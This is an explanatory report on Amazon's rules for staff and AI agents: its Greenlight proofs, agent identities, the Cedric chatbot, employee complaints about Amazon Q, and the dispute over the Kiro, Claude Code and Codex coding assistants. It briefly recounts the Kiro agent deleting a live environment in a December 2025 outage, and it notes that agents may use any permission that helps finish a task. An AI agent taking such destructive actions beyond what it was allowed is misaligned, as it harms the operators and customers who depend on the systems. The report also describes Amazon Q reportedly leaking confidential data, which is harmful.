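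Schmidt discussed Greenlight at re:Invent that week. In an interview reported by Knight (2026) in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*, he asked, "Can you prove with certainty that that data is or is not accessible?" He said this sounds simple but is very hard in a complex system spread over many machines. He also said people at Amazon still approve security measures that could be intrusive. According to EconoTimes' summary of his remarks, they should challenge an AI's conclusion and ask how they can prove it.

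Such a proof depends on the rules and on an accurate description of the system. Software can detect when two rules conflict, but a person has to notice when rules are consistent but bad. In the December outage, a rule against deleting live environments would have stopped Kiro regardless of the engineer's permissions. If the rule had only copied those permissions, it would have allowed the deletion, and Greenlight could have proved that Kiro was following it.

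Much of Amazon's approach to staff carries over to agents. According to Recall's summary of the May 2026 interview, Schmidt said Amazon gives each agent an identity, passes along the identity of whoever called it, and logs what it does. An agent working for the robotics engineer can then access only what she is allowed to see, and investigators can trace its actions to her request. Narrow permissions and a second person's approval for drastic changes also make sense for both staff and agents.

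Checks based on working habits are less useful for AI agents than for employees, because an agent may legitimately work at three in the morning from a data centre. Agents also need tighter permissions than the people they work for, because an engineer who can delete a live system will usually hesitate to do so, while an agent may use any permission that helps it finish the task.

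## Amazon's rules for staff and how they have worked

Amazon also has written rules on which AI tools its staff may use and what information they may enter. The public has learned about these rules from leaked documents and spokespeople's replies to reporters, and hardly at all from Schmidt.

### The policy of February 2024

By February 2024, a year after its lawyer's warning about ChatGPT, Amazon had a written policy. In a staff email quoted by HR Grapevine, the company acknowledged that generative AI can seem "to make life easier", but told employees not to use third-party tools for "confidential Amazon work" or enter confidential data into them.

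In October 2024, Kim's *Amazon quietly rolled out a new AI chatbot* described the rule more broadly than the email did, as a ban on external AI tools "for business purposes". Under the email's wording, an employee could presumably still ask ChatGPT to explain a public programming standard. In practice the two versions are close, because Amazon's loose definition of confidential data covers most documents an employee would want help with.

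HR Grapevine also reports a concern that the company behind a tool may claim rights over what employees give it, and that later output may resemble Amazon's confidential information. The article links this to the lawyer's 2023 message, but her quoted words were about training, so the concern probably belongs to the 2024 policy. Ownership is a separate problem from a leak, because a provider whose terms gave it a licence to an engineer's unreleased code could reuse that code lawfully. If the terms also gave the provider rights over the output, Amazon might ship software it didn't fully own.

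Amazon's spokesperson replied in February 2024 that the company had "safeguards in place", including guidance on accessing third-party services and protecting confidential information. Kim received much the same answer that October. Guidance is the only safeguard mentioned in either statement. According to an internal document Kim obtained, external tools were unavailable for security reasons, so Amazon may also have blocked some of them.

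Schmidt does not appear to have explained publicly how Amazon approves an outside tool, who decides, or how long a decision takes. He also does not appear to have connected his three questions to a decision on any named product. His December 2026 remarks, as EconoTimes reported them, were about what AI agents can access.

### Cedric

Amazon built an internal chatbot, Cedric, for employees who may not use ChatGPT. By October 2024, after a pilot, it had opened Cedric to all employees. According to the document that Kim obtained, staff could use Cedric to summarise documents, turn meeting notes into emails and write Amazon's customary six-page memos "in seconds". They could also upload a spreadsheet and ask what a vice president would say about it. Amazon built Cedric on Anthropic's Claude, through Bedrock, rather than on its own Titan model.

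The document called Cedric "safer than ChatGPT", which seems fair with regard to data handling. Cedric did not use prompts to train the underlying model or send them to outside developers, and it kept chat histories in an encrypted database. Amazon cleared software developers and AWS employees to use it with "highly confidential data". Kim mentions no such clearance for other staff, though those in finance or personnel handle some of a company's most sensitive files.

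Amazon also barred employees from using Cedric's output outside the company or relying on it for a decision with a "legal or similarly significant effect on an individual", which would presumably include a dismissal. For code, the document directed them to Amazon Q. Kim gives no reason for keeping the output inside Amazon, but a summary of confidential files is itself confidential, and Amazon would be responsible for a mistake in a letter to a customer.

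The document bluntly explained why staff needed Cedric. It said that more than a year after the release of ChatGPT Enterprise, Amazon's employees were "left behind the curve" because they had so few safe options. It predicted lower job satisfaction and slower decisions than at companies that had adopted such tools. People inside Amazon had evidently concluded that restricting outside chatbots had significant drawbacks.

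An approved tool makes shadow AI less tempting because employees gain less by breaking the rules. Suppose an engineer must turn twenty pages of confidential design notes into a memo by three o'clock. Pasting the notes into ChatGPT might save her two hours if she has no approved tool. Cedric would save her most of that time within the rules, so she would gain from ChatGPT only what it does better. This stops working if Cedric is noticeably worse than ChatGPT, or if her clearance doesn't cover the notes. Kim gives no figures on how many people used Cedric or whether they used ChatGPT less afterwards.

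### What employees reported about Amazon Q

Platformer's *Amazon’s Q has ‘severe hallucinations’ and leaks confidential data in public preview* appeared in December 2023, three days after AWS announced the assistant Amazon Q. In leaked internal documents, employees reported that Q was producing "severe hallucinations" (confident false statements) and "leaking confidential data", including the locations of AWS data centres, internal discount programmes and unreleased features. An employee had marked the incident "sev 2", a level serious enough to page engineers at night and have them work through the weekend.

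Amazon first replied that employees were giving feedback through the usual channels and that "no security issue was identified as a result". After publication, its spokesperson said, "Amazon Q has not leaked confidential information."

Both accounts could be partly true, because the employees were complaining about made-up answers as well as leaks. A false address for a data centre discloses nothing, and a correct one might have come from a public planning record. But a real discount that AWS had never announced would be a leak, perhaps from staff documents that Q could look up. Platformer did not publish the answers, so outsiders can't check them. The "sev 2" label shows that somebody at Amazon took the matter seriously, but it doesn't establish that data had leaked.

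HR Grapevine later described the complaint as a claim that Q could "hypothetically" reveal confidential data, but the words Platformer quoted describe a leak already under way. Either way, the episode was awkward for Amazon because its executives had just promoted Q as more secure than consumer chatbots.

### The dispute over coding tools

Engineers later objected much more openly to the restrictions on coding assistants. Amazon had released its own, Kiro, in July 2025. The main rivals were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and a tool from the startup Cursor. According to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), Amazon changed its internal guidance on Codex to "Do Not Use" that October, after an assessment of about six months. It briefly gave Claude Code the same label, but removed it after a reporter asked about it.

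In November two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, told engineers in a memo that Kiro was now Amazon's recommended tool. They said the company would keep supporting the tools already in use but did "not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools". An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the memo.

By February 2026, teams needed formal approval to use Claude Code or another third-party assistant on production code or live products, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026). About 1,500 employees backed a call on an internal forum for Amazon to formally adopt Claude Code. They argued that the restrictions slowed them down and did not reflect how widely engineers already used such tools. Critics also wanted controls matched to particular risks instead of one broad restriction. TechRepublic describes Amazon's reason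 for the restrictions as the need to protect its code and customers' data.

Some engineers also objected on commercial grounds, because AWS was selling customers access to Claude Code through Bedrock. In *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, Tangermann quotes one who predicted customers would ask why they should trust a tool "that we did not approve for internal use".

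Amazon relented in May 2026, when Jim Haughwout, the vice president in charge of its software-building tools, announced that engineers could use Claude Code at once and Codex the following week, both running on Bedrock. According to The Technology Express, a spokesperson confirmed that teams no longer had to get separate approvals or arrange their own setup or computing capacity. The company added that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, but Amazon had spent six months steering them towards it, so the figure doesn't show which tool they preferred.

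Amazon has not publicly reversed that decision. Its most recent guidance to engineers is a memo published in October 2026. According to *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), senior engineers used the memo to urge colleagues to bring AI into their daily work "as soon as possible", but defined the job by its results rather than by any technology. The memo concerns how Amazon judges engineers and doesn't loosen the rules on data. So in late 2026 an engineer can apparently use Kiro, Claude Code or Codex through Amazon's own systems, but the 2024 rule against putting confidential data into a third-party tool still seems to apply to personal accounts with the companies that make them.

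### Security reasons and sales reasons

Amazon had a good security reason to keep its code out of Claude Code when the tool sent prompts to Anthropic's own service. That reason is much weaker when Claude Code runs on Bedrock, because the model then runs inside AWS under data terms that Amazon writes, and Kiro itself relies largely on Anthropic's models. A rule meant only to protect confidentiality would have barred the direct service and allowed the Bedrock version. Amazon adopted roughly that rule only in May 2026, after months of complaints, even though AWS was already offering the Bedrock version to customers.

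The November memo reads more like a product plan than a security notice. DeSantis and Treadwell told engineers that they played "a critical role shaping these products" and that Amazon used their feedback to "aggressively improve them". Reuters described the guidance as a move to bolster Kiro. The brief ban on Claude Code also suggests that Amazon had not found a grave security problem, since it is unlikely to have lifted the ban because of a journalist's call if it had. Codex is harder to judge because six months is long enough for a serious security assessment, but Reuters does not report any findings.

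Even when coding assistants use models on Bedrock, there are fair security reasons to approve only a few of them. A coding agent can still run commands with an engineer's permissions, and reviewers have to check each additional tool and keep it up to date. These reasons don't favour Kiro in particular, and Kiro was the agent involved in the AWS outage of December 2025.

By November 2025, Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and agreed to sell OpenAI $38 billion of cloud services over seven years. By June 2026, its computing deals with OpenAI were worth up to $100 billion, according to Platformer. Amazon therefore gains when its partners' tools succeed, even though it competes with them through Kiro. Running all three tools on Amazon's own cloud suits its sales staff as well as its security staff, so the May decision is not evidence that security concerns prevailed.

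### Duplicate tools in the retail business

Standardising a few coding assistants does not limit what engineers build with them. According to a February 2026 internal document on Amazon's retail business, "AI is making our tool duplication problem worse". The document's explanation, as reported in The Bridge Chronicle's *Amazon Internal Report Warns of “AI Mess”*, is that engineers can now build in minutes software that once took weeks, so they make a new tool instead of looking for an existing one. The effort of building software used to discourage duplicates, and Amazon's habit of working in small independent teams makes them hard to track. Teams also feel less pressure to retire redundant tools, according to Shopifreaks (2026).

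Employees who aren't engineers also build software with AI. Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, recounts in *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* (2026) that she produced 100,000 lines of code with AI after 25 years without writing any. She says the company's AI tools are designed for everyone, with or without a technical background.

A bigger problem than wasted effort is that AI tools often make their own versions of company data, such as summaries or searchable indexes, which can outlast the original. In one case from the document, an internal system called Spec Studio showed details of private code after the owners had restricted access to it. The exact cause isn't clear from the accounts. One possibility is that the system stored a description of the code while other teams could still read it, and the description kept its old permissions after the code became private.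 An engineer from another team could then still ask about the code and get an answer.

Schmidt's rule that an assistant should return only what the user may see at that moment would prevent this only if the tool checks the original file's permissions each time it uses the copy. Duplicate tools make this check harder to enforce. If five teams have each built a similar tool that copied the code, there are five copies to find, and fixing one tool leaves the code exposed in the other four.

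Amazon planned to use AI to flag risks and spot duplicate tools, and then to nudge teams into merging them. Nudging is reasonable for saving money, but it is inadequate when a tool shows people private code, because somebody needs the authority to switch that tool off.

Meanwhile, Amazon was pressing for more use of AI. About 60% of its retail engineering teams had adopted AI practices by February, and Amazon expected that to reach 80%, according to People Matters. More than 700 teams were using AI Teammate, which analyses chats, documents and tickets. Amazon's spokesperson defended the push, telling Business Insider that the biggest gains in speed and innovation had come from using AI throughout software development. Even if true, this doesn't address what happens to the copied data.

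Some Amazon employees used Meshclaw, an internal agent platform, to run unnecessary tasks that raised their scores on internal leaderboards of AI use. Asked about needless AI use by staff, Amazon told PYMNTS that a small team had developed the tool in question to automate repetitive work. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told Platformer that Amazon had been measuring the wrong thing and had switched to other measures.

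Amazon's security staff can probably find most of these tools by monitoring calls to models, but they can't tell from the calls what a tool has stored, who can read it or whether the original has since become private, so they could still miss a leak. To find that out, Amazon would need an inventory of derived copies that links each one to its source.

### Bans compared with approved alternatives

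Security companies often argue that bans only lead employees to hide their AI use. Brooke Johnson, who runs human resources and security at the software company Ivanti, makes this argument in *Everyone’s using AI at work. Here’s how companies can keep data safe* (Goldman, 2025): "You don’t want employees to get better at hiding AI use." Ivanti found that nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work hide it completely from management. Goldman also cites a study in which Varonis, a data security firm, found employees using unapproved AI apps at nearly all companies. A company is counted if even one employee uses such an app, so an employer of Amazon's size would almost certainly be counted whatever its rules. Goldman gives no sample size for either finding, and both companies sell security products.

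IBM paid for a more informative survey of 1,000 full-time American office workers, run with help from the research firm Censuswide. Lawrence reports in *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* that 80% used AI in their jobs, but only 22% relied solely on their employer's tools. Among workers aged 18 to 24, 35% said they were likely to use only personal AI apps, compared with 14% of everyone else. Nearly 40% preferred external tools because the features were better.

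These figures probably overstate the problem. The survey included only people already familiar with AI tools, and IBM sells the kind of workplace product that Lawrence recommends. Using a personal app also doesn't always break a rule or reveal a secret, because some employers allow it and some prompts are harmless. The preference for better features is the most useful result, since it suggests that an approved tool has to be good as well as available. Amazon's engineers made the same point when they asked for Claude Code despite having Kiro.

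None of the three surveys compares companies that ban outside tools with companies that offer a substitute, so they can't show that bans cause concealment. Rules do influence some people. Jacob DePriest, the security chief of the password company 1Password, told Goldman that its policy on acceptable AI use had made many employees too cautious. A ban might therefore stop careful employees, who were unlikely to paste in a secret anyway, but not careless ones.

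The choice is also less stark than Johnson's argument implies. Amazon kept its restriction on outside chatbots and added Cedric, then routed Claude Code and Codex through Bedrock. This is better than a ban alone because employees get the help they want and Amazon keeps control of the data. It is also better than offering an approved tool with no restriction, because some people will always prefer the chatbot they use at home.

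Amazon's security staff could measure how well the combination works by comparing traffic from company laptops to outside chatbots before and after Cedric's launch, and again around May 2026. This comparison would be better evidence than a vendor's survey, but Amazon does not appear to have published one.
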